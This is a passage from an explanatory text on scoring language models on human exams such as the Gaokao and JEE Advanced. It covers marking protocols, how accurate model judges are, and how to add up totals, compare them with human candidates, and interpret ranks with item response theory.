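Models' answers are typed. Lei and colleagues point out that handwriting normally counts in Chinese essays, and estimate that leaving it out could change an essay's mark by one or two points. In other subjects, handwriting matters when the marker can't read it. The Hong Kong Examinations and Assessment Authority (考評局) warns that candidates may lose marks for illegible handwriting, which can't happen with typed answers. The fairest solution is to type out the students' answers too, keeping their spelling mistakes and unfinished lines.

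Length is harder to equalise, because a candidate has limited time and often limited space, while a model can produce several pages for a four-mark question. Where a rubric gives a mark for each valid point, every extra sentence is another chance to earn one. Long answers may also make markers disagree more. The Cambridge study found lower agreement on questions where the rubric allowed more valid points than there were marks. Testers can put the exam's space limit in the prompt, and the rubric should include a rule for marking answers that contain both a right statement and a wrong one.

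Markers may work out that a model wrote the answers even if nobody tells them. Tidy headings, bullet points, perfect spelling and a summary at the end of a short physics answer all give it away. A teacher who suspects a model might mark it more harshly, or might trust fluent working and skim it. Removing the formatting helps, as long as the content stays the same. Testers can also ask the markers afterwards to guess which answers came from models. If they are right 90% of the time, the marking was not really blind.

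### A marking protocol

A tester can borrow most of what is needed from the exam boards:

1. Collect students' answers to the same questions, covering a range of marks, with the official marks if possible. Type them out in the same plain format as the models' answers.
2. Have senior markers try the rubric on a sample of both. They should settle which unexpected methods are valid, how much working a right answer needs, and what to do about copied text and contradictions.
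3. Test each marker on answers with agreed marks before they start.
4. Shuffle the students' and models' answers together, and give each marker one question at a time, without names or totals.
5. Have two people mark every answer independently. Average their marks if they are within a limit fixed in advance. Otherwise use a third marker and average the closest two, and send any remaining disputes to a senior marker.
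6. Ask the markers which answers they think came from models.
7. Publish the answers, the rubric and every separate mark, including the marks from before any dispute was settled.

Ten questions, five models and twenty students make 250 answers and 500 marks, plus the disputes. Most of the marking is of students' answers, but these are needed to interpret the other results. If the markers give students three points more than the official marks, they have probably been generous to the models as well. If the markers differ from each other by 8% of the marks on models' answers and by 5% on students' answers to the same questions, that would be evidence for Lei and colleagues' claim that models are harder to mark. Publishing each marker's marks separately lets other researchers apply a different rule for disputes and see whether the models' ranking changes.

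## Having a language model do the marking

Marking open responses by hand takes a lot of work. GAOKAO-Bench has 1,030 open-response questions, so two teachers marking every answer from five models gave about 10,300 marks, and each new model would add another 2,060. Harder material takes longer. In *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking about 1,300 university-level proofs (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). Many testers therefore use a model judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. Marking open responses is harder for a model than checking whether a short answer matches the key, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to do in *MathEval*.

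### How a model judge works

1. Give the judge the question, the reference answer, the rubric, the maximum mark and the answer, without naming the model that wrote it.
2. Ask the judge to go through the rubric point by point, quote the part of the answer that earns or loses each mark, and then give a total.
3. Check that the total matches the separate marks and doesn't exceed the maximum.
4. Have teachers mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's marks, and compare the two.

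As in step-by-step reasoning, the reasons should come before the mark so that they can influence it.

Zhang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on GAOKAO-Bench. Teachers wrote rubrics that split each reference answer into scoring points, and GPT-4-turbo marked the answers at temperature 0. They then compared its marks with the average of two teachers' marks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two markers put the answers in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation ranged from 0.825 to 0.864, depending on which model had written the answers. For answers by GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it fell from 0.854 to 0.820 when GPT-4-turbo marked without the rubric.

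The totals out of 750 look less reassuring:

| Model | Science: teachers | Science: judge | Difference | Humanities: teachers | Humanities: judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 447 | 440 | −7 | 485 | 535 | +50 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 434 | 428 | −6 | 480 | 523 | +43 |
| ERNIE-Bot | 333 | 348 | +15 | 397 | 436 | +39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 300 | 314 | +14 | 368 | 408 | +40 |
| ERNIE-Bot-turbo | 274 | 262 | −12 | 306 | 328 | +22 |

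The marks for objective questions are the same in both columns, so the differences come entirely from the open responses. The judge gave every model too many marks in the humanities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that science rubrics are more explicit, while humanities marking depends on whether the meaning of an answer matches a scoring point. GPT-4-0314's humanities total is 50 marks too high, which cannot be seen from its rank correlation of 0.852.

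### Why correlation is not agreement

Suppose teachers give five scripts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 marks out of 10, and three judges mark the same scripts:

| Judge | Marks | Rank correlation | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two marks to every script | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1.00 | +2 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Is off by at most one mark | 3, 3, 6, 5, 8 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
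| Gives every script 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The first judge's marks correlate perfectly with the teachers' but are wrong on every script. The mean signed error, which is the average of the judge's mark minus the teachers' mark, shows this problem. But positive and negative errors can cancel out in that average, as the second judge's do, so testers also need the mean absolute error.

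Weighted kappa combines order and accuracy in one number. In its usual form, with squared differences, it is

1 − *D*(same) / *D*(shuffled)

*D*(same) is the average squared difference between the two marks for the same script. *D*(shuffled) is the average squared difference if you pair each of the teachers' marks with every one of the judge's marks. For the first judge, these are 4 and 12, so kappa is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling the judge's marks would give. Squaring makes one error of four marks count as much as sixteen errors of one mark.

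The third judge has a lower mean absolute error than the first, though it can't tell a good script from a bad one. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five models that marked short essays by physics undergraduates and by AI. With only the marking guidance, the models' average mark was about 13 points out of 100 away from the human average. Adding five sample scripts with their marks reduced this to 3.2, less than the 6.8 points by which human markers differed from each other. But the rank correlation with the human marks was only 0.03. The samples had shown the models where marks usually fall without helping them rank the essays. The human markers' own rank correlation with each other was 0.05, so there was hardly any agreed ranking for the models to match.

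Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models mark 28 students' discrete mathematics exams using a strict prompt and one more generous with partial credit. The generous prompt lowered every model's average error. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error in the exam total fell from 12.7 marks to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few scripts, the drop in correlation could be due to chance. Even so, a tester can't tell from the error alone whether the model became better at distinguishing between students or just less harsh.

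### What current judges get wrong

Gonzalez and colleagues had seven judges mark five models' proofs for 272 problems, counting a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. But GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. The judges often rewarded a convincing structure even when a step or an assumption was missing.

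DeepSeek-V3's pass rate, 72.2%, was closest to the experts'. It passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones, and these errors partly cancel out:

0.677 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722

About 21% of its verdicts were wrong, although its pass rate was off by less than five points.

The errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, the scores Llama 4 Maverick gave were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, apparently because it deducted marks for omitting routine steps that experts don't require. A judge like this could make a model look stronger in one branch of mathematics than another when the only difference is in the marking.

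School physics is easier to mark. Yeadon and colleagues gave the same five judges 1,151 answers to GCSE, A-level and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks. When given the official solution, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average error of 6.5% of the available marks. Three human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 5.1%, which slightly understates their error because each marker's vote helped decide the majority. On 771 answers to university exam questions, with no solutions available, the judges' errors were between 20% and 25%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all these answers, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

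When they had no solution to mark against, all five judges gave full marks to 13 physics answers that the human markers gave zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer, about 4.2 million newtons, included the weight of the water but not the pressure of the air above it. The correct total is 28 million. Judges can also be too strict. All five gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards when the textbook had rounded it to 9.4.

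Language models marking olympiad proofs agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to six problems and inserted errors to make 48 flawed ones. Two experts marking them had a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of 14 models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. With one standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.35 marks too many out of 7, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. The inserted errors were subtle by design, so the results probably understate how well models would mark an entrance exam.

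Some judges rarely give marks in the middle of the scale. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, an olympiad judge built from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its average scores for different models correlated with experts' at 0.93 and 0.96 on two sets of problems. But *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that ProofAutoGrader marked 98 "almost correct" solutions as fully correct. Averages over many answers can agree well even when the individual marks don't, so these correlations don't show that the judge gives partial credit accurately.

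Models can also mark unfamiliar methods too harshly. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of teaching assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with one group 67% of the time and with the other 63%. The model often found the same mistakes as the assistants but took off more marks for them. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, or for using a different approach from the instructor's.

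### Style, family and repeated runs

A judge may give an answer higher marks for superficial features such as formatting or length. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick favoured proofs with more LaTeX formatting, though the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.16) and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect. A length bias is harder to study because longer answers are often more complete. A tester can check for one by adding repetition to some answers and having the judge mark them again; the repetition should not raise the marks.

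Testers also worry that a judge will favour models from its own family. On GAOKAO-Bench, GPT-4-turbo gave 40 to 50 extra humanities marks to OpenAI's models and 22 to 39 to Baidu's ERNIE models, which fits this suspicion. But the science totals show no such pattern, and better-written answers could explain the difference. Newer evidence is against a large effect. After allowing for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues put the family preference between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Durham essays, the judges gave AI-written work lower marks than students' work, while human markers rated the two equally.

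The same judge can also give the same answer different marks on different runs. Ospanov and colleagues ran each judge 16 times at a low temperature and took the most common mark. On average, this raised weighted kappa by about 5% compared with a single run.

### What improves the marking

Of the remedies with measured effects, a rubric written for the particular question is among the most useful. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this on 435 olympiad and university competition proofs that experts had marked out of 7:

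| What the judge received | o3: mean absolute error | o3: mean signed error | GPT-5: mean absolute error | GPT-5: mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 1.71 | +1.03 |
| With a reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 1.40 | +0.80 |
| With a rubric | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.02 | −0.18 |
| With both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.06 | +0.30 |

Rubrics helped all six judges tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts used the same rubrics for their own marking, so some of the improvement comes from the judges and the experts applying the same rules, which is also what an exam board wants.

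Gonzalez and colleagues concluded instead that improving the rubric further would help little. When they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, the correlation between its marks and the experts' marks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had marked with the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have agreed with them less. The result shows that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly ignored the extra rules, but it doesn't show whether a rubric matching the experts' standards would help.

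Detailed criteria may improve marking only if the judging model is capable enough. *ESSAYBENCH* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced general scoring of Chinese essays with questions specific to each essay type. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the rank correlation with human preferences rose from 0.749 to 0.816, but with DeepSeek-V3 it went from 0.674 to 0.667.

The reference answer must also be right. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong solutions to the school and textbook questions, the average error of the five judges' combined mark was 32%, compared with 8% with correct solutions and 13% with none. With correct solutions, the number of wrong answers to which all five judges gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of right answers to which they all gave zero rose from 9 to 12.

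Using several judges has limited benefit. The five judges' average mark was no more accurate than the best single judge's marks, and all five had made the same mistake about the swimming pool. *PhysElite* (2026) averaged three judges' marks on physics olympiad answers, after instructing the judges to identify the main steps and check each one. Agreement between the judges was 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.95 between two human experts.

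Ospanov and colleagues had the judge write a justification for each mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each one was, returning more often to the promising or uncertain ones. Compared with taking the most common of 16 marks, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and lowered its mean signed error from 1.38 to 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

Formal proof checking can remove the judge's opinion. In a language such as Lean, the model writes each step as code, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the exam question. If the model wrote its proof in ordinary language, a second model has to translate it and may fill a gap in the proof. The program would then accept a better proof than the first model wrote. The check also gives no partial credit, and it can't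 mark an explanation of why a metal conducts electricity.

### When a judge is good enough

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on the comparison. Suppose the same judge marks models A and B:

measured gap = true gap + (*b*(A) − *b*(B)) + random error

Here *b* is the judge's mean signed error on each model's answers. If the judge is equally generous to both models, the two errors cancel. On GAOKAO-Bench, the signed errors ranged from +22 to +50 in the humanities and from −12 to +15 in science, spreads of 28 and 27 marks. The judge was therefore about as reliable for comparing models in the humanities as in science, even though its humanities totals were much further from the teachers'.

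The judge ranked all five models in the same order as the teachers did. Errors of this size were too small to reverse GPT-4-0314's 88-mark lead over ERNIE-Bot in the humanities. But in science, the teachers put GPT-3.5 26 marks ahead of ERNIE-Bot-turbo, and the judge put it 52 ahead. A 26-mark error in the other direction would have eliminated the lead. Even if the judge were equally generous to every model, comparisons with human candidates would still be skewed, because it didn't mark the candidates' papers.

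The random error shrinks as the number of answers grows. If the judge's error on one answer has a standard deviation of 15% of the marks, and each model answers 20 equally weighted questions, the random error in the gap has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2/20) = 4.7 points, so a three-point lead means very little. With 500 questions, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point, but the difference between *b*(A) and *b*(B) stays the same however many answers the judge marks.

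To estimate that difference, teachers need to mark a random sample of each model's answers. A sample of students' answers isn't enough, because a language model that marks those well may mark models' answers badly. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law exams, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human marker. It needed 0.50 to pass, and scored 0.60 on solutions written by people but 0 on solutions written by models. A language model can help teachers mark the sample by summarising the answers. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) gave its human markers o4-mini's summary of each proof, and their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly, so the summaries probably didn't sway them.

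As with the automatic marking of short answers, the tester can then use the sample to correct each model's score. If the judge gives a model 78% overall, and teachers mark its sampled answers 6 points lower on average than the judge did, the corrected score is 72%. With 50 sampled answers per model and the same 15-point standard deviation, the correction to the gap between two models has a standard error of 3 points, which is small enough to confirm a ten-point lead but not a three-point one.

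## Adding up a total and ranking it against human candidates

After marking every answer, the tester adds up the marks, and many reports then compare the total with those of real candidates. Choices made in both steps can change a model's result by dozens of marks. In 2025, two teams gave the same model the same JEE Advanced papers, and their totals differed by 82 marks.

### From scoring rates to 750 marks

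To turn GAOKAO-Bench's scoring rates into a total out of 750, Zhang and colleagues added this amount for each subject:

*R*(objective) × *M*(objective) + *R*(open) × *M*(open)

*R* is the model's scoring rate on that part of the subject, and *M* is the number of marks the part is worth in the real exam. For example, GPT-4-0314 scored 44.4% on objective chemistry questions and 35.0% on open ones. If each part is worth 50 marks, chemistry adds 22.2 + 17.5 = 39.7 marks to the total.

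The total depends on which subjects go into it. GPT-4-0314 got 38 more marks in the humanities stream than in the science stream, and ERNIE-Bot got 64 more. Some provinces, including Shandong, now let candidates choose three of six optional subjects, each worth 100 marks. If the objective and open parts count equally, GPT-4-0314 would get about 228 marks out of 300 in biology, geography and history, based on its scoring rates, but only 159 in physics, chemistry and politics. A tester who chose the subjects after seeing the results could add 69 marks. The choice can also change which model scores higher. In chemistry, biology and politics, ERNIE-Bot would get about 15 marks more than GPT-4-0314, although its science total was 114 marks lower.

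*Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, gives totals for one real exam, the 2025 papers from Shandong. ByteDance's own model, Seed1.6-Thinking, scored 648 with science subjects, the second highest of the five models tested, and 683 with humanities subjects, the highest. DeepSeek R1 received only the text of the questions, while the other models also received the images. ByteDance later repeated the chemistry and biology papers with sharper images, and its model's science total rose to 676. ByteDance gives no new totals for the other models, so the 676 can't be compared with their earlier totals.

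ByteDance also gave every model full marks for the English listening section, which carries 30 of the 150 marks for English. Without those marks, Seed1.6-Thinking's 648 out of 750 becomes 618 out of 720. GAOKAO-Bench instead scales up the marks from the rest of English, which leaves a wider gap between strong and weak models. If one model earns 90% of the other 120 marks and another earns 30%, they get 138 and 66 with full marks for listening, a gap of 72, but 135 and 45 with scaling, a gap of 90.

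To rank a total, the tester also has to pick a province. AUT's *Gaokao Tier 1 Scores 2025* (2025), a list from a New Zealand university, gives the first-tier cutoff as 521 in Shandong, 592 in Zhejiang and 400 for science candidates in Tibet. A total of 550 would be 29 marks above the cutoff in Shandong and 42 below it in Zhejiang. Shandong also converts candidates' marks in the optional subjects according to rank before adding them up, so a model's raw total is not quite on the same scale as the cutoffs. GAOKAO-Bench's main totals can't be ranked because they combine questions from 13 years of exams, which no candidate sat as a single paper.

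### Scaling up a partial paper

Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the people who took JEE Advanced in 2023. That exam had 102 questions, of which they could use the 65 without images, worth 229 of the 360 marks. With confidence thresholding, GPT-4 earned 49 marks. They scaled this up to the whole exam:

49 / 229 × 360 = 77

The top 20% of candidates scored about 70 or more, and the top 10% scored about 97 or more. Arora and colleagues therefore placed GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

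More than a third of the 77 marks come from questions that GPT-4 was not given. The calculation assumes that the questions with images were as hard on average as the others, so that GPT-4 would have earned the same 21% of their 131 marks. If it had earned a different share *r*, its total would have been 49 + 131 × *r*.

| Share earned on questions with images | Total out of 360 | Position |
|---|---|---|
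| 0% | 49 | Outside the top 20% |
| 16% | 70 | At the top-20% line |
| 21% | 77 | Between the two lines |
| 37% | 97 | At the top-10% line |

GPT-4 could have done much better on the missing questions without reaching the top 10%, but a drop of about five points would have put it on the edge of the top 20%.

Some evidence suggests that the missing questions would add more than 28 marks, and some suggests fewer. They are mostly in physics and chemistry, where GPT-4 did better than in mathematics. If the 2023 image questions were spread across subjects as in the rest of JEEBench, and GPT-4 did equally well with and without images in each subject, they would add about 31 marks, for a total of 80. But models usually do worse on questions with figures. In the Iranian doctoral exams, figures lowered scores by roughly an eighth to a third. A similar drop would put GPT-4's total between 68 and 74,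 a range that includes the top-20% line. These estimates assume a GPT-4 that can see images. In the real exam, the text-only version that Arora and colleagues tested would have had to guess or leave the image questions blank.

The organisers publish how many candidates solved each question, so one could check the assumption for people. ALLEN's *Even the Toppers Could not Score 100% Marks*, an article from a coaching company, quotes a 2025 figure of only 1.44% for the tenth mathematics question in Paper 1. That was a counting problem without a diagram, so text questions can be among the hardest. Averaging these rates separately for questions with and without images would show which group was harder for candidates. The model would still need a separate test, because a diagram that helps a student may make the question harder for a model.

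### 336 marks or 254?

ByteDance also tested models on JEE Advanced 2025, and concluded that its own Seed1.6-Thinking and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would both have ranked in India's top 10. Outlook Business reports Gemini's total as 336.2 out of 360 (*Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*). The best human candidate scored 332, according to JEE (Advanced)'s official 2025 results. Mukherjee and Ghosh gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same exam for mmJEE-Eval, and it scored 254, or 285 with confidence thresholding.

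| | ByteDance | Mukherjee and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images of the questions | Images of the questions |
| Language | Not stated | English and Hindi |
| Samples per question | 5 | 10 |
| Marking | JEE rules, "regardless of format" | Official marking scheme |
| Date | Published in June 2025 | Tests from July to October 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's total | 336.2 | 254, or 285 with thresholding |

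The first thing to work out is how many questions separate the two totals. The 2025 exam had 24 single-correct, 21 multi-correct, 42 numerical and 9 matching questions. Getting everything right earns 360 marks, and getting everything wrong loses 75. If a model answers a share *p* of each type correctly and never earns partial credit, its total is

360 × *p* − 75 × (1 − *p*)

A total of 336.2 then corresponds to about 95% of questions right, and 254 to about 76%. Mukherjee and Ghosh measured Gemini's accuracy on these questions as 77.4%, which roughly matches their total. The gap between the two totals is about 18 questions out of 96, too many to explain by a small difference in adding up.

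Several of the differences between the tests explain very little:

- **Language.** Gemini did no worse in Hindi. Mukherjee and Ghosh's comparison of the two versions implies 79% right in English and 83% in Hindi. (These average 81%, which matches Gemini's score for all seven years better than its score for 2025, so the label on the comparison may be wrong.)
- **Missing questions.** JEE (Advanced) (2025), the first official paper, has 16 questions per subject, and so does the second, JEE (Advanced) (2025). That makes 96. mmJEE-Eval has 95 of them, and the counts by type show that the missing one is a single-correct physics question worth three marks.
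- **Number of runs.** Averaging ten runs instead of five makes a total more precise but doesn't raise or lower it systematically. ByteDance seems to have averaged, since all three totals that Outlook Business lists are multiples of 0.2, as the average of five whole numbers must be. Gemini's accuracy in mmJEE-Eval has a stated uncertainty of only 0.8 points, or about three marks.

Voting could explain more of the gap. If ByteDance had combined its five samples into one answer per question, the better comparison would be with Mukherjee and Ghosh's thresholded total of 285, which also uses voting. The gap would still be 51 marks.

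The marking of numerical answers probably matters too. The official papers instruct candidates to truncate or round their answers to two decimal places. Mukherjee and Ghosh's prompt asked only for "appropriate decimal places", and a candidate following the official instruction would have avoided the extra digit that made them reject Gemini's 0.162. Numerical questions carry 168 of the 360 marks, so this mistake could lose a model many marks. But it would have to affect about 20 of the 42 numerical questions to account for the whole gap. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 291 and 300 under the same rules, so the mistake can't have been that common unless Gemini 2.5 Pro gave extra digits much more often than they did.

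ByteDance's phrase "regardless of format" is ambiguous. It may mean that the markers accepted a correct answer however the model wrote it, which would raise scores compared with marking by a strict program. It may also mean that they gave either full marks or a deduction on every type of question, with no partial credit, which would lower scores.

Image quality could also explain the 82-mark gap, since sharper images raised the Gaokao score of ByteDance's own model by 28 marks. But Mukherjee and Ghosh found that removing the diagrams lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 13 percentage points and GPT-5's by 17, or roughly 57 and 73 marks. Blurred diagrams would therefore have to lower scores more than missing ones to explain the whole gap. Blurred text could lower scores more than blurred diagrams, but Mukherjee and Ghosh describe their images as high-resolution.

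In the mmJEE-Eval results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the 2025 questions was only two points lower than GPT-5's, but its total was 37 marks lower. It lost nearly five marks for each question it got wrong, while GPT-5 lost about three and a half. The largest loss comes from choosing a wrong option on a multi-correct question, which scores six marks less than a right answer. Gemini may have made this mistake often, or the software may have misread its answers to these questions. The totals and the accuracies may also have come from different runs. A breakdown by question type would narrow down the possible explanations.

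OpenAI's o3 shows a similar gap. Heltar's *ChatGPT o3 Scores AIR 4 in JEE Advanced 2025*, a company blog post, gives it 327 marks, while Mukherjee and Ghosh give it 240. A blog post is weak evidence, but it makes it less likely that the gap in Gemini's scores comes from a fault affecting only Gemini. ByteDance also had little reason to inflate the score of a rival that beat its own model. Gemini's score of 254 therefore seems more likely to be too low than its score of 336.2 is to be too high.

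A good part of the gap remains unexplained. Neither team states the reasoning budget or the maximum reply length for Gemini, and a low limit could cut off its answers to the hardest questions. ByteDance also doesn't give its JEE prompt or say exactly which version of Gemini it tested on this exam. The obvious next step is to run one version of the model on the 96 English questions with both sets of prompts and marking rules, then read the replies that receive different marks.

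### How precise a total is

Even without such differences, a score would vary from one paper to the next, because a paper contains only a small sample of the questions that the setters could have asked. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 80% correct, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for 190 questions and 4.1 for 95. About 95% of the time, a score will be within two standard errors of the model's long-run average, which is about 6 points either way for 190 questions and 8 for 95.

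mmJEE-Eval's 190 entries for 2025 are 95 questions in two languages: 32 in chemistry, 32 in mathematics and 31 in physics. If a model always got both versions right or both wrong, the second version would add nothing and 4.1 would be the correct figure. If the results were unrelated, it would be 2.9. GPT-5's results in the two languages have a correlation of about 0.57, which makes the 190 entries worth about 121 independent questions (190 divided by 1.57). For a single run, the standard error at 80% is then 3.6 points.

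Negative marking makes totals vary more, because a wrong answer can lose marks. On the 2025 exam, a model that gets 80% of each question type right and earns no partial credit has a standard error of about 18 marks, which falls to about 10 at 95%. The first-placed candidate that year scored 332 and the tenth scored 317, a gap of 15 marks. A model at their level could place first on one paper and outside the top ten on another of the same difficulty.

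More runs don't reduce this uncertainty. Mukherjee and Ghosh found that ten runs were enough to estimate Gemma 3 27B's average score to within about half a point, but only on those particular questions. That half-point margin is the relevant one for claiming only that a model would have come first in 2025, since every candidate answered the same questions. A claim that the model is better than India's top students has to allow for the larger uncertainty.

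The comparison of GPT-4 with candidates in 2023 used only 65 questions. At a score of 21%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, or 18 marks on the 360-mark scale. The cutoffs for the top 20% and top 10% are 27 marks apart, so GPT-4 could easily have scored outside that range with different questions.

### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile is the percentage of candidates who scored lower, so it depends on who sat the exam. In 2025, 180,422 people took both papers of JEE Advanced, so the 80th percentile corresponds to a rank of about 36,000. Heltar puts the number who took the earlier exam, JEE Main, at over 1.5 million. If nobody eliminated at that stage would have done better, the same rank is at about the 98th percentile of that larger group. Outlook Business wrote that Gemini had outperformed more than a million candidates, but most of those would have taken only JEE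 Main.

High percentiles can also sound better than they are. According to Heltar, about 17,500 candidates get a place at one of the institutes, so a rank of 36,000 would usually be too low for admission, even though it is ahead of 80% of a strong field. A good total doesn't guarantee a rank, either. In 2025, the common rank list required at least 74 marks overall and at least 7 in each subject, so a model with 100 marks in physics and chemistry and 5 in mathematics would not have been on it.

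The difficulty of the exam also changes from year to year. The top human score was 348 in 2021, 314 in 2022, 341 in 2023 and 355 in 2024, according to Careers360's figures from the official reports. It was 332 in 2025 and 330 in 2026, according to JEE (Advanced) (2026). Gemini's 336.2 would have beaten the top human score in 2022, 2025 and 2026, but not in the other three years. A rank should therefore compare a model only with candidates who took the same paper.

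Candidates work under conditions that a model usually doesn't face. In 2025 they had six hours for 96 questions, or three minutes and 45 seconds each on average. Heltar reports that o3 spent more than nine minutes on a question about reading a vernier scale and still got it wrong. A student who did that would have less time for the other questions. Mukherjee and Ghosh didn't impose a time limit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure makes the comparison with people imperfect. Candidates may also be tired by the end of the second paper, whereas a tester can start a new conversation for each question.

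A model can also have several attempts. Averaging the totals from five runs estimates its score on a single attempt, which can fairly be compared with a candidate's. Voting over ten answers gives the model help that no candidate has. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right would be worse still, because a candidate has to choose one answer without being told which is right. In one of Mukherjee and Ghosh's tests, GPT-5 was right 84% of the time on a single attempt, but got every question right at least once in three attempts. (The percentages for repeated attempts are all multiples of 1/34, so this test probably used only 34 questions.)

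### What to state alongside a rank

A reader needs the following before taking a model's rank seriously:

- the year of the exam, which questions the model answered and how many marks they carry
- any marks that the tester assumed or scaled up, such as for listening or for questions with images
- the optional subjects, and whether the tester chose them before seeing the results
- the language and form of the questions, the exact model version, the prompt, and the limits on reasoning and reply length
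- the total for every run and how the tester combined them, with totals from voting listed separately
- the marks in each subject and for each question type, and the rules for rounding and partial credit
- where the human marks came from, how many people sat the exam and how they qualified for it
- how long the model took, and the range of ranks that its runs would have earned

If the missing details of ByteDance's test supported it, a careful version of the headline would read, "Over five runs without a time limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 336 out of 360 on the 2025 papers, four marks more than the best of 180,422 candidates."

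## What a score says about ability

Item response theory, which Inep uses to score Brazil's ENEM, estimates a candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A tester can use it to place a language model on the same scale as human candidates, but the score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a student.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The theory describes each test taker by one number, ability (*θ*). The scale usually sets 0 at the average ability of a reference group of people and one unit at that group's standard deviation. Each item has a curve giving the chance of a right answer at every level of ability.

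In the simplest version, the Rasch model, items differ only in their difficulty, *b*:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%.

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones. This is discrimination, *a*, which sets the steepness of the curve. If *a* is 2, the chance of a right answer rises from 12% one unit below the item's difficulty to 88% one unit above it. If *a* is 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so a right answer is weak evidence of ability. The third property is guessing, *c*, the chance that even a very weak candidate has of picking the right option. The three-parameter formula combines them:

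P(right) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

ENEM items have five options, so *c* is 0.2 if weak candidates choose at random. A candidate whose ability equals *b* then has a 60% chance of answering correctly, instead of the 50% chance if *c* were zero.

Exam boards estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from the answers of many people. The simplest measure of difficulty, the share of people who answer correctly, goes up when a stronger class takes the test. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, point out that these values don't depend on the sample in this way. But that holds only if the same curves also fit the new test takers, and they may not fit a language model.

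### Equal marks, different estimates

An invented test has three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with *a* = 2 and *c* = 0.2. Ana gets only the hardest item wrong and Bruno gets only the easiest wrong, so both have two right answers out of three.

We estimate their abilities by first calculating how probable each pattern would be at each level of ability. At *θ* = 0, the chances of a right answer to the three items are 0.905, 0.600 and 0.295. The probability of Ana's pattern is 0.905 × 0.600 × (1 − 0.295) = 0.38, and that of Bruno's is (1 − 0.905) × 0.600 × 0.295 = 0.017.

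| Ability | Weight | Probability of Ana's pattern | Probability of Bruno's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| −1 | 0.607 | 0.139 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.382 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.357 | 0.008 |
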